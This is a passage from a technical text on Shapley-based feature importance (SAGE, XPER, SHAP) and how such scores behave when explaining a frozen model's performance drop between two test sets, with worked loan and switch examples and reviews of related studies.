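A feature's score can also depend on the removal rule. SAGE, the method from Covert and colleagues, gives x1 and x2 scores of 1 and 9 on test set A under either rule, because the features are independent there. On test set B, the two rules give different scores. If the features are normally distributed and only x1 is visible, marginal removal sets x2 to its overall average of 0, so the prediction is x1. Conditional removal sets x2 to its average among cases with the same x1, which is −0.5·x1, so the prediction is x1 − 1.5·x1 = −0.5·x1. The table shows how much each coalition reduces the mean squared error compared with a constant guess.

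| On test set B | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| x1 visible | −2 | 0.25 |
| x2 visible | 6 | 6.25 |
| x1 and x2 visible | 7 | 7 |
| SAGE score of x1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| SAGE score of x2 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

When x1 is high on test set B, x2 tends to be low and the label tends to be slightly low. Marginal removal doesn't give the model this information, and the model predicts a high label, whereas conditional removal does provide it. Both scores drop with either rule, but even the sign of x1's score depends on the rule, although the model, data and metric are the same.

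### A change in one feature that lowers the score of another

Correlation can also cause trouble when it doesn't change. Let it be 0.5 on both test sets, and let the true coefficient of x2 fall from 3 to 1. Without any correlation, this change left the score of x1 at 2. With it, the scores are as follows:

| | Minus the MSE on A | Minus the MSE on B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −36 | −26 | +10 |
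| x1 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| x2 | 21 | 9 | −12 |
| Performance | −10 | −14 | −4 |

The score of x1 falls from 5 to 3, which is half the drop in the model's performance, even though x1's own link to the label hasn't changed. On test set A, 2 of the 5 points come from x1's own coefficient and 3 from its correlation with x2. On test set B, the coefficient still contributes 2 points, but the correlation contributes only 1 because x2 now predicts the label less well. If x1 is income and x2 is the loan amount, a weaker effect of the loan amount makes income look less important too.

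The largest fall in score identifies the right feature in this case, where x2 still loses the most, but it doesn't always. Suppose the correlation stays at 0.5 and the true coefficient of x2 stays at 3, but that of x1 falls from 1 to 0. The score of x1 again falls from 5 to 3, while the score of x2 falls from 21 to 18. So x2 loses more than x1, even though only x1's true coefficient has changed. This happens because a change in covariance is multiplied by the model's coefficient, which is three times as large for x2.

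### Different reference data

By default, XPER fills in withheld features with values from the test set it is scoring, but the feature scores would still add up exactly with values from elsewhere. An analyst comparing two test sets therefore has to choose between using each set's own data as the reference and using test set A's for both.

Suppose the mean of x2 rises from 0 to 2 on test set B, while the correlation is back at zero and the coefficients and noise are the same as on A. The model correctly predicts the resulting rise in the label, so its errors don't change. If each set supplies its own reference data, the score of x2 stays at 18, because shifting a mean doesn't affect covariances. If A supplies the reference data for both sets, the values that replace a withheld x2 are too low by 2 on average. This lowers the average prediction by 6 and adds 36 to the squared error. Revealing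 x2 removes that error, so its score rises to 18 + 36 = 54, and the baseline falls from −30 to −66.

The two figures answer different questions. A score of 54 measures how much the model benefits from knowing x2 compared with assuming that B's cases resemble A's. A score of 18 compares it with a random draw from B itself. To see how much the reference data matter, the analyst can compute the score for every combination:

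| Score of x2 | Reference data from A | Reference data from B |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases from A | 18 | 54 |
| Test cases from B | 54 | 18 |

Let φ(B, A) be the score with test cases from B and reference data from A. The change in the score then splits exactly:

φ(B, B) − φ(A, A) = [φ(B, A) − φ(A, A)] + [φ(B, B) − φ(B, A)]

The first bracket is the part due to the test cases, +36, and the second is the part due to the reference data, −36. A score can therefore stay the same because two large changes cancel out. But the split depends on the order of the changes. If the reference data change first, they contribute +36 and the test cases contribute −36. Averaging the two orders gives zero for both parts, so the large changes no longer show. The four scores are therefore more useful than any single split.

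With a nonlinear model, a change in the reference data can change a feature's score even when the case being explained and that feature's own distribution stay the same. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) derives SHAP scores for a probit model, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability with an S-shaped curve, assuming two independent, normally distributed features. If the intercept is 0, both coefficients are 1, and the case has x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the formula gives x1 a score of 0.30 when the variance of x2 in the reference data is 1, but 0.26 when that variance is 4. When x2 varies more, more of the values filled in for it fall where the curve is flat and x1 makes less difference. The result concerns predictions, but a performance score that uses the same filled-in predictions would generally change too.

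### Features that work only together

A fault in one feature can lower another feature's score even when the two are uncorrelated. Suppose a staircase has a switch at each end, and its lamp is on when exactly one switch is up (an exclusive-or). A model predicts the lamp's state from records of the two switches. On test set A, the switches are independent, each is up half the time, and the model is always right. On test set B, the record of one switch is scrambled, so it is unrelated to the switch's true position.

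| Visible features | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| first switch | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second switch | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Neither record is useful on its own. The gain of 0.5 on test set A requires both, so each switch scores 0.25. On test set B, both switches score zero. The report therefore attributes half of the drop to each switch, even though one of the records is still perfect.

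No other method could do better than the Shapley value with the same data. Whichever record is scrambled, both records and the lamp look like three unrelated coin flips, so the data can't show which record it was. The equal split partly reflects this uncertainty, which only outside information, such as a visit to the staircase, could resolve.

Both switches' scores can fall even when the analyst can tell which record was shuffled. Suppose the first switch is up 90 per cent of the time, and the fault shuffles the first switch's record across the cases. Accuracy falls from 1.0 to 0.82, because a shuffled position still matches the true one 82 per cent of the time. If the analyst knows that one record was shuffled, she can now work out that it was the first. The second switch's record alone still predicts the lamp's state correctly in 90 per cent of cases, as on test set A. If the second record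 had been shuffled, the lamp's state would be unrelated to both records. Yet the scores fall from 0.09 to 0 for the first switch and from 0.41 to 0.32 for the second. Each falls by 0.09, half of the drop in accuracy, because only the performance of the full coalition has changed.

The table below lists the cases. Scores are from XPER unless otherwise noted. In the last row, x1 and x2 are the two switches in the original version.

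| What changed from A to B | Performance | Baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance, 10 to 30 (R²) | 0.50 → 0.25 | −0.50 → −0.25 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.90 → 0.45 |
| Noise variance, 10 to 30 (minus MSE) | −10 → −30 | −30 → −50 | 2 → 2 | 18 → 18 |
| Correlation, 0 to −0.5 | −10 → −10 | −30 → −24 | 2 → −1 | 18 → 15 |
| The same, SAGE with conditional removal | −10 → −10 | −20 → −17 | 1 → 0.5 | 9 → 6.5 |
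| True coefficient of x2, 3 to 1, at correlation 0.5 | −10 → −14 | −36 → −26 | 5 → 3 | 21 → 9 |
| Mean of x2, 0 to 2, own reference data | −10 → −10 | −30 → −30 | 2 → 2 | 18 → 18 |
| Mean of x2, 0 to 2, reference data from A | −10 → −10 | −30 → −66 | 2 → 2 | 18 → 54 |
| One of two switch records scrambled (accuracy) | 1.0 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.25 → 0 | 0.25 → 0 |

### The dispute over marginal and conditional removal

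The sign of a score can depend on the removal rule, and researchers haven't agreed on which rule is right. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) refers to an ongoing debate, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy. Most of the arguments concern SHAP and single predictions, but they also apply to performance because its calculation uses the same fill-in values.

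*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for marginal removal. It treats a model's inputs as causes of its output, regardless of what causes what in the real world. To find out what an input does, one should therefore set it to a value and leave the other inputs alone. Learning that an applicant has a high income is a reason to expect a larger loan, but typing a high income into the model doesn't change the loan field. The withheld inputs should therefore keep their overall distribution. SHAP's inventors had presented conditional removal as the ideal and marginal removal as an approximation to it. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal removal is the correct method and that attempts to improve on it were a mistake.

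The main example is a model that returns x1, a fair bit, and ignores x2, an exact copy of x1. Conditional removal gives x2 a SHAP score of 0.25 when the bits are 1 and −0.25 when they are 0, while marginal removal always gives x2 a score of 0.

Suppose the label equals x1 on two test sets, A and B, and x2 is a copy of x1 on A but unrelated to it on B. A model that uses only x1 predicts perfectly on both. With conditional removal and squared error, the SAGE score of x2 falls from 0.125 on A to 0 on B, while that of x1 rises from 0.125 to 0.25. An analyst might conclude that the model had lost x2 as a source of information and switched to x1, although it never used x2. With marginal removal, the scores are 0.25 for x1 and 0 for x2 on both sets.

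Kumar and colleagues consider both rules seriously flawed, because marginal removal creates cases that may never occur and conditional removal requires a model of how the features are related. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) adds that conditional removal is highly sensitive to sparse data. If few applicants share the visible values, the fill-in values come from those few, so the scores may differ by chance between two test sets.

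Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right removal rule depends on the purpose. They call marginal removal true to the model because it gives credit only to features that the model uses. Conditional removal spreads credit among features that carry the same information, which they call being true to the data. They tested each rule on a task that they expected to suit it.

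For the first task, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the LendingClub platform. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score, set up to ten of them to their averages in that order, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. Ranking by marginal scores produced a much larger fall. This was almost bound to happen, because setting a feature to its average in a logistic regression changes the log odds by the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly the marginal SHAP score.

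The second task used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise and fitted a lasso regression, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, and both beat a random ranking. Marginal scores reflected the correlations better with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, but an analyst with a frozen model can't switch to one.

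Conditional scores can be nonzero even for a feature that isn't in the model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, body mass index received a nonzero score and the other features' scores shrank. Chen and colleagues suggest using this to detect whether a model relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers left out.

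Distinguishing the two purposes helps less in choosing a removal rule for a drop in performance than for a prediction, because the drop depends on both the frozen model and the changed data. If the analyst suspects a broken input, marginal removal helps because it ignores inputs that the model doesn't use. If she wants to know which measurements still carry information about the label, conditional removal is better. Under either rule, a change in one feature can lower another's score. For example, when x2's true coefficient falls from 3 to 1 and the correlation is 0.5, x1's SAGE score falls by 2 under marginal removal and by 2.5 under conditional removal.

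A third rule, causal removal, uses causal knowledge about the features. It changes a withheld feature only if a visible one influences it. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that the scores usually called "interventional" are marginal scores, since they ignore how features influence each other. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends causal removal for explaining a causal system as a whole, and conditional removal when the causal relations are unknown.

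With causal removal and a correlation of −0.5, x1 has a SAGE score of 0.625 if x1 influences x2 and there is no other link between them, but −0.625 if x2 influences x1. The model, the data and the correlation are identical in both cases, so the analyst would have to know which feature influences the other to get the sign right, just as with mechanism switching.

Another option is to choose different fill-in values. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) studied language models and concluded that no existing rule for choosing these values is more broadly applicable than the others. In one example, a classifier gave the text "plot is fun but vague" a 0.71 probability of being a negative review. Replacing "plot" with "script", a plausible substitute, raised the probability to 0.82 because "script" carried a signal of its own. This made "plot" appear to count against the negative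 rating. Lu suggests using values that are as uninformative as possible about the label. With two test sets, however, a value that is uninformative on A may be informative on B.

### Separating a feature's own contribution from its correlations

If correlations are the problem, one could try to remove them before measuring importance. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) use a form of optimal transport to transform the features into new variables that are independent of each other. They then measure how much the best possible prediction of the label still varies when all but one of the new variables are fixed. They pass this importance back to the original features, weighted by the square of how strongly each feature responds to each new variable. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) is another attempt to separate the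 effects of interactions from those of correlations.

In a linear model with normally distributed features, the method of Du and colleagues reproduces a classical way of dividing R². Let S be the symmetric square root of the correlation matrix, which is the matrix that gives the correlation matrix when multiplied by itself. For two features with variance 1, the importance of the new variables is

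c1² = (S11·β1 + S12·β2)² and c2² = (S12·β1 + S22·β2)²

and the scores of the original features are

S11²·c1² + S12²·c2² for x1 and S12²·c1² + S22²·c2² for x2.

With a correlation of −0.5, S has 0.966 on the diagonal and −0.259 off it. For β1 = 1 and β2 = 3, this gives c1² = 0.036 and c2² = 6.964, and the scores are 0.5 for x1 and 6.5 for x2 (in units of variance). These match the SAGE scores with conditional removal. In this case, the method gives x1 a positive score, but that score still falls when the correlation appears.

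Du and colleagues want their method to credit a feature for any signal it carries, even if another feature carries the same signal. They don't aim to prevent such falls. If x1 and x2 are exact copies, one version of the method gives each the entire explained variance, so the scores add up to twice the total. The linear formula instead gives each a share that approaches half as their correlation approaches 1. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a family of measures whose results depend on the settings of the transformation.

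The method also describes the best possible predictor for each data set, which may not be the frozen model. For example, if the features are uncorrelated and the true coefficient of x2 rises from 3 to 4, the score of x2 rises from 9 to 16 while the frozen model gets worse.

To measure what x1 adds on its own, an analyst could use Du and colleagues' conditional incremental value, the average variance of the best prediction when every feature except x1 is fixed. They prove that, under squared error, both leave-one-out retraining and a version of permutation importance that draws replacement values conditionally measure this quantity. In the linear example, it equals β1²·(1 − correlation²), so x1 can't lose importance because of a change in x2's coefficient. It still depends on the correlation, and is zero when x1 and x2 are exact copies.

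The table below compares the score of x1 under five measures in two of the cases above. The measures have different units, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Measure | True coefficient of x2 falls from 3 to 1, correlation 0.5 | Correlation goes from 0 to −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| XPER | 5 → 3 | 2 → −1 |
| SAGE, conditional removal | 3.5 → 1 | 1 → 0.5 |
| Permutation importance | 2 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
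| Disentangled feature importance | 3.5 → 1.5 | 1 → 0.5 |
| Conditional incremental value | 0.75 → 0.75 | 1 → 0.75 |

Nothing about x1 changes in either case, but each of the five measures changes in at least one. The true coefficient of x1 stays constant in both, and the analyst could estimate it by fitting a new linear regression to each test set. In the first case, the estimates would also show that the coefficient of x2 had fallen from 3 to 1. But this works only if the relation is linear and the regression includes every relevant feature. It also doesn't divide the drop among the features, because a coefficient is not measured in units of performance.

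## Whether a changed score shows that the model uses different information

A frozen model can't literally use income less on test set B than on test set A. Suppose that income's score is lower on B and the analyst has ruled out side effects of correlation and reference data. Whether the model uses income less in some other sense then depends on what "using information" means.

### Three meanings of "the information a model uses"

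For example, a lender's model might use one yes-or-no feature, whether an applicant missed a payment last year. Half of the applicants missed one. The model gives them a default probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1, and these probabilities are exactly right on test set A.

"Using" the payment record can mean that the function responds to it, as when switching the entry from no to yes raises the predicted probability by 0.8. It can also mean how much information the record contains about default, which is a property of the test set alone. Or it can mean how much the model reduces its loss by using that information. SAGE and XPER scores measure this last quantity, which depends on both the function and the data.

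The function gives the same output for a given input in A and B, but the two test sets can contain different inputs. In the earlier loan model, for example, the external credit score makes no difference on a test set of existing customers. Du and colleagues draw a related distinction between statistical importance, a feature's role in the best possible prediction for a population, and algorithmic importance, its contribution to one particular fitted model.

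### When a score equals an amount of information

Information theory measures uncertainty about a label by its entropy:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) · log2 p(y)

A label with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with odds of nine to one has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once the features are known. Mutual information is the difference:

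I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

On test set A, the payment record carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about default.

The matching measure of performance is cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. The loss is 0.152 bits if that probability was 0.9 and 3.322 bits if it was 0.1.

Covert and colleagues prove that SAGE scores measure information if the analyst uses this loss and conditional removal and if the model is optimal, meaning that it predicts the true probabilities. The value of a coalition S is then I(Y; X_S), and a feature's score is

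φ_i = Σ over all S ⊆ D∖{i} of [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · I(Y; X_i | X_S)

The last factor is the conditional mutual information, the amount by which adding feature i to S further reduces uncertainty about the label. The score is therefore a weighted average of the information that the feature adds to each coalition, and it can't be negative. With squared error, the last factor is instead the reduction in the label's unexplained variance.

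Conditional removal matters because it turns an optimal model for all the features into an optimal model for any subset of them. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) calls the assumption of an optimal model optimistic, but argues that trained models approximate one, so their scores approximate amounts of information. Covert and colleagues provide some evidence for this. For each of five data sets, they drew 1,500 to 5,000 subsets of features, trained a new model on each subset, and compared its performance with the total SAGE score of its features. The correlation was 0.99 for bank marketing data and 0.86 for breast cancer data, but only 0.49 for images of handwritten digits. These models were trained and tested on the same kind of data. A frozen model has not been trained on test set B, so there is much less reason to expect it to be close to optimal there.

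### Information minus misfit

The same mathematics also covers models that are not optimal. Let F(X_S) be the model's predicted probabilities when only the features in S are visible. Its average loss has two parts:

average loss with S = H(Y | X_S) + M(S)

The first part is uncertainty that no model could remove using those features. The second, which we can call the misfit, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities p and the predicted probabilities q:

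M(S) = average of Σ p(y | X_S) · log2 [ p(y | X_S) / q(y | X_S) ]

This is the extra loss from predicting q when the truth is p. Covert and colleagues use this split for the full model, to show which predictions are optimal. It holds for every coalition, because a model with some features withheld still produces predicted probabilities. Since SAGE's v(S) is the loss with no features minus the loss with S,

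v(S) = I(Y; X_S) + M(∅) − M(S)

The value of a coalition is therefore the information in it, plus the misfit with no features, minus the misfit with S. M(∅) is the same for every coalition and has no effect on what a feature adds. Linearity then gives

change in score = change in information share − change in misfit share

where the shares are the Shapley values of the information game I(Y; X_S) and the misfit game M(S). This equation doesn't require an optimal model or a particular removal rule.

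In the lender's example, suppose staff at one new branch fill in the payment record at random, and staff at another branch reverse its coding, entering "yes" for applicants who paid on time.

| Test set | Default matches the entry | Information | Misfit | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| B, random entries | 50% | 0 | 0.737 | −0.737 | 1.737 |
| B, reversed entries | 10% | 0.531 | 2.536 | −2.005 | 3.005 |

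The score falls furthest at the branch where the entries are reversed, but the record there still carries 0.531 bits, as much as before, and swapping the codes would fully restore the model's performance. At the other branch, no recoding would help, and the lender would do better to ignore the record and predict 0.5 for everyone. If the entry matches the outcome about 73 per cent of the time, the score is zero although the record still carries 0.16 bits.

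An analyst generally can't tell from the size of the fall in the score whether the information is gone or the model uses it incorrectly. Suppose the record has four equally common codes, and the model predicts a 0.9 probability of default for codes 1 and 2 and 0.1 for codes 3 and 4. In one version of test set B, half of the applicants with each code default. In another, everyone with code 1 or 3 defaults and nobody with code 2 or 4 does. In both versions, the model gave a probability of 0.9 to half of the actual outcomes and 0.1 to the other half, so the loss is 1.737 and the score is −0.737. But the codes carry no information about default in the first version, whereas they carry one bit in the second because they determine the outcome exactly.

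The decomposition also explains why, when the true coefficient of x2 fell from 3 to 1 in the running example, the SAGE score of x2 fell by 12 but performance fell by only 4. With squared error, the information is the label variance that the features account for, and the misfit is the mean squared gap between the model's prediction and the best possible one. The information share of x2 fell from 9 to 1 and its misfit share rose from 0 to 4. Only the misfit lowered performance. The 8 units of lost information didn't, because the label's variance also fell by 8, so there was less to predict. In general,

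performance change = −(change in H(Y | X_D)) − (change in M(D))

where H stands for the unexplained variance if the metric is minus the MSE. What counts for performance is the uncertainty that remains, not the amount that the features remove.

### Features the model ignores

Suppose the lender also records whether each applicant received a reminder letter. In test set A, everyone who missed a payment received a letter and nobody else did, so the two records are identical. The model uses only the payment record.

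Under conditional removal, the reminder record still gets credit because its value determines what the calculation fills in for the payment record. The same happened with the unused copy of x1 in an earlier example. Either record alone is worth 0.531 bits, and each gets a score of 0.266. Covert and colleagues show that two features that determine each other always have equal SAGE scores under this rule, whichever one the model uses.

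Suppose the new branch reverses its payment codes but records the reminders correctly. The reminders are as informative as before, yet their score falls from 0.266 to −1.002. When a reminder is visible, the calculation now fills in "no missed payment", so the model gives a low default probability to the applicants who are most likely to default. The scoring assigns half of the misfit to the reminder record, although the model has never used that record and the record is correct.

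An ignored feature can also become informative without any change in its score. Suppose that, on both sets, a tenth of applicants dispute their payment record, independently of what it contains. On A, disputes have no relation to default. On B, the outcome contradicts the record for exactly those applicants who dispute it. The model ignores disputes and still matches the outcome 90 per cent of the time, so its loss remains 0.469 and the scores stay at 0.531 for the payment record and 0 for disputes. But the information in the two features together has risen from 0.531 bits to 1 bit, so a model trained on B could predict every default. The score for disputes stays at 0 because their information share and their misfit share are both 0.234 and cancel out.

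Marginal removal gives a score of zero to every feature the model ignores. A drawback, as Covert and colleagues point out, is that race may get a score of zero even if the model depends on postcodes that are correlated with race.

Marginal removal also measures information less well. In test set A, the payment and reminder records always agree. Suppose one model reads only the payment record, and another reads both and predicts 0.5 if they disagree. The two models make the same predictions for every real applicant.

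| Removal rule | First model (payment, reminder) | Second model (payment, reminder) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.266, 0.266 | 0.266, 0.266 |
| Marginal | 0.531, 0 | 0.266, 0.266 |

Only marginal removal distinguishes the two functions. But in the second model, it gives the payment record alone a score of 0.363 bits, although the record carries 0.531 bits of information. Half of the fill-in values conflict with the record, which lowers the prediction for an applicant with a missed payment from 0.9 to an average of 0.7. The resulting misfit of 0.168 bits comes from combinations of values that no real applicant has. Even an optimal model can therefore have misfit under marginal removal, and its scores then don't equal amounts of information.

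In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023), Michiels, De Vos and Suykens accept both rules, as Chen and colleagues do, but propose an algorithm that combines them so that users don't have to choose. Combining the rules would help with ignored features but not with reversed codes, which can lower a score under either rule.

### Measuring the meanings separately

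Some methods measure what a model responds to without using the label. *Explaining by Removing* describes a game that compares the model's partial predictions with its own full prediction. With cross-entropy loss and conditional removal, the game measures how much information the features carry about the model's output, even if the model isn't optimal. In the lender's example, the payment record carries 0.531 bits about the output on all three test sets, so this measure correctly shows that the reversed codes didn't change how the model responds. But the measure also depends on the distribution of the inputs, so it can change when the model's function doesn't. If 90 per cent of applicants had missed a payment instead of half, it would be 0.211 bits, because the output would vary less.

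Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, also work without labels. They divide the uncertainty of a model's predictions among the features and recommend this for finding the source of a covariate shift. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) monitors the distributions of the features' SHAP values, also without labels. Neither approach can detect the reversed codes, because the entries are still half "yes" and half "no" and the distribution of the predictions is unchanged.

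If labels are available, an analyst can separately measure how strongly the labels, the predictions and the errors depend on the features. In *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020) do this by calculating a set of Shapley values for each. They measure dependence mainly by distance correlation, which is zero only if two variables are independent. Calculating the set for the labels doesn't require a model.

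One application used a model of mortality risk trained on 3,370 people, half of them women, from a US health survey. The model was tested on a group of men, a group of women and a balanced group. In the women-only group, the predictions depended significantly less on systolic blood pressure than the labels did, and the errors depended on it more than in the other groups. This suggests that blood pressure was informative for women but that the model didn't represent the relationship well. The analysis is presented as a proof of concept, not a medical finding.

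They also simulated a frozen model while the true effect of one feature gradually doubled and that of another fell to zero. The SAGE scores followed how strongly the labels depended on each feature, not how strongly the errors did. The errors depended most on the feature with the growing effect, even though its SAGE score was rising. Separate measures show this, but they are not in units of performance and don't sum to the drop.

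### What would justify the stronger claim

A feature's importance scores on the two test sets are not enough to show that the feature has become less informative or that the model fails to use it properly. Three checks help, but each fails in some cases.

She can calculate both scores with the same reference data, so that a change in the fill-in values can't explain the result. In the lender's example this would change nothing, because the payment entries have the same distribution on every version of the test set. Using the same reference data can also hide a change in information. Suppose that 90 per cent of applicants on B have missed a payment and the model's probabilities are still right. Then 82 per cent of applicants default, so there is less uncertainty to remove, and the record provides only 0.211 bits of information. With B's own reference data, the score falls to this value. With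 A's, it stays at 0.531, because the model without the record would predict a default probability of 0.5, and the score includes the 0.320 bits gained by correcting that prediction to the actual default rate.

Conditional removal adds another difficulty because it also takes the relationships between features from the reference data. If the lender stops linking reminders to missed payments, the reminder record's score is 0 with B's reference data but −0.368 with A's, because the calculation with A's data still infers missed payments from reminders.

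The analyst can measure the available information by fitting a new model to part of test set B and testing it on the rest. Covert and colleagues call the improvement of the best possible model over the best constant guess "universal predictive power". Apart from sampling error, a new model's improvement over that guess can't exceed the information in the features. The improvement would approach 0.531 bits with reversed entries and zero with random ones. The analyst can then estimate the misfit that retraining could remove by subtracting the new model's loss from the frozen model's. However, she has to fit a separate model for every coalition to divide the available information among the features.

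Such a model may also fail to find information that is there. In the staircase example, a logistic regression without an interaction term would find nothing in the records of the two switches, even when both are accurate. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this limitation into a definition. They choose a class V of permitted models and define usable information as

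I_V(X → Y) = lowest average log loss in V without X − lowest average log loss in V with X

An encrypted message, for example, has as much mutual information with a secret plan as the original text, but hardly any usable information for a reader who can't decrypt it. If V contains every possible model, usable information equals mutual information. For a suitable class of linear models, usable information equals R² times the variance of the label. In the running example, the coefficient of x2 falls to 1 on test set B, where the features contain 2 units of usable information for a linear model, but the frozen model's SAGE scores sum to −2. An analyst who chooses the frozen model's class for V can estimate how much retraining the same kind of model would recover.

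Usable information can't be negative, because the permitted models can always ignore the features. A frozen model can't start ignoring them. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the corresponding measure for a single case can be negative, and that its average over a different distribution from the training data is not, strictly speaking, usable information. The same caution applies to a frozen model's score on test set B.

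The estimate also needs enough data. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, its error is no greater than

4 · (complexity of V) + 2·B·√( 2·ln(1/δ) / n )

where n is the number of cases and B is a bound on the size of the log probabilities. If no predicted probability is below 5 per cent, B is about 3. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.67 bits, more than all the information in the payment record. With 100,000 cases it is 0.07 bits. This is a worst-case guarantee and actual errors will usually be smaller, but a small test set B may not be enough to show that information has disappeared.

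Finally, the analyst can switch the feature's value in the model's input, leaving everything else alone, to see whether the model's output responds to the feature. The table compares the result with the scores computed using conditional removal and each set's own reference data.

| What happened on B | Feature | Score, A → B | Information share, A → B | Change in prediction when switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
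| Random payment entries | Payment record | 0.531 → −0.737 | 0.531 → 0 | 0.8 |
| Reversed payment entries | Payment record | 0.531 → −2.005 | 0.531 → 0.531 | 0.8 |
| Reversed payment entries, reminders recorded | Reminder record | 0.266 → −1.002 | 0.266 → 0.266 | 0 |
| Disputes reveal wrong predictions | Dispute | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.234 | 0 |

The intervention identifies the features the model ignores, but it doesn't distinguish random entries from reversed ones. Like marginal removal, it can also produce inputs that never occur, such as payment and reminder records that contradict each other.

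The lender could also test whether faulty recording raised the loss. It could check the true payment history of a sample of applicants at the branch with random entries, correct their records and run the frozen model again. If the loss returns to 0.469, payment history still predicts default and the recording was at fault. If the loss stays high, the relation between missed payments and default has changed. Refitting a model to the branch's original records could not separate these two cases, because the random entries carry no information about default in either.

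## What tests with known causes show

When researchers alter test data on purpose, they know why a model does worse on it, so they can check whether a method finds the right cause. Other tests use unplanned changes, for which the best check is to fix the suspected cause and see whether performance recovers. The models below all classify people, images or transactions. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to use differences in importance scores to explain why a language model does worse on one benchmark than on another.

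### A unit error and blood lead

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) provide some support for importance scores in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. They trained a model to predict deaths, using five cycles of NHANES (a US health survey) from 1999 to 2008, and tested it on the three cycles from 2009 to 2014. They divided the model's loss for each person among the features, so a positive score means that a feature made the prediction worse.

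In one test, researchers converted the weights in the last two cycles from kilograms to pounds without changing the model, so a 70 kg person was recorded as 154 kg. The error was easy to see among people who died, because the inflated weights led to many misclassifications, and weight had very high loss scores in those cases. It was not clearly visible among survivors, because higher weight lowers the model's predicted risk of death, so the inflated weights moved predictions for this group closer to the correct outcome.

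An average over everyone would have mixed these two opposite effects. Chen and colleagues could see the error because they looked at individual scores and separated the people who died from those who survived. SHAP scores for the predictions were less helpful because, although skewed in the affected cycles, they had the same general shape as in the training data. An analyst who didn't already know which cycles to compare might have missed the problem.

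The second test used an unplanned change. The model's loss was much higher in the later cycles than in the training data, and so were the loss scores for blood lead. Chen and colleagues took the ten people in each period with the highest loss scores for blood lead and hid that feature from the model. This showed that the blood lead values had raised its loss more in the test data than in the training data, as the scores had indicated.

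This confirms that the scores describe the model's behaviour for those 20 people, whom the researchers selected using the same scores. It is weaker evidence about the drop as a whole. The model was also fitted to the earlier data, so overfitting may account for part of the difference, and the test doesn't explain why blood lead became more harmful.

A broader check on the later cycles supports using loss scores rather than prediction scores. Hiding the features with positive loss scores reduced the model's average loss. Hiding features with either positive or negative prediction scores did not.

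### Mechanism switching on artificial shifts

Zhang and colleagues tested mechanism switching on three kinds of data in which they controlled the shifts. In the simplest, a hidden group variable G is closely related to the label Y. Three features depend on Y, and two of them also depend on G. The frozen model is a logistic regression that uses the three features but not G. Its accuracy on test set A is 87 per cent. It relies mostly on the third feature, X3, which contains a lot of information about G. The coefficient of X3 is 1.99, and the other two are about 0.4 each.

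When the researchers changed only the relation between G and Y, the method attributed the whole change in accuracy to P(Y | G). When they changed only how X3 depends on G and Y, it attributed the change to that mechanism. In a third version, they changed P(Y | G) and also made X1 uninformative. The method attributed the whole drop to P(Y | G), which is plausible because the model hardly used X1. In a fourth version, they changed both P(Y | G) and the mechanism for X3, and the method attributed a substantial share of the drop to each. The correct shares are unknown, so this test shows that the method found the right mechanisms, but not that it divided the drop correctly between them.

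The researchers also tried a SHAP heuristic. It finds the features whose distributions differ significantly between the two sets, takes their mean absolute SHAP scores on test set B, and rescales these to sum to the drop. The sum is exact only because of this rescaling. The heuristic failed completely on the synthetic data because it can't attribute any of the drop to the mechanism for Y.

The failure is weak evidence about SAGE or XPER. The heuristic uses prediction scores from one test set, whereas explaining a drop as a sum of importance changes requires performance scores from both. Zhang and colleagues did not include a comparison of performance scores between the two sets. It would have faced a similar obstacle, though, because G is not an input to the model. At best, a fall in X3's score could have led an analyst to look for something that X3 was a proxy for.

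Mechanism switching also did badly when its candidates were wrong. With only the variables' individual distributions as candidates, it assigned large shares to P(X3) when the real change was elsewhere. In a separate simulation with only an outcome shift, using the correct graph gave P(X) a share of zero, but reversing the arrow split the change between two mechanisms.

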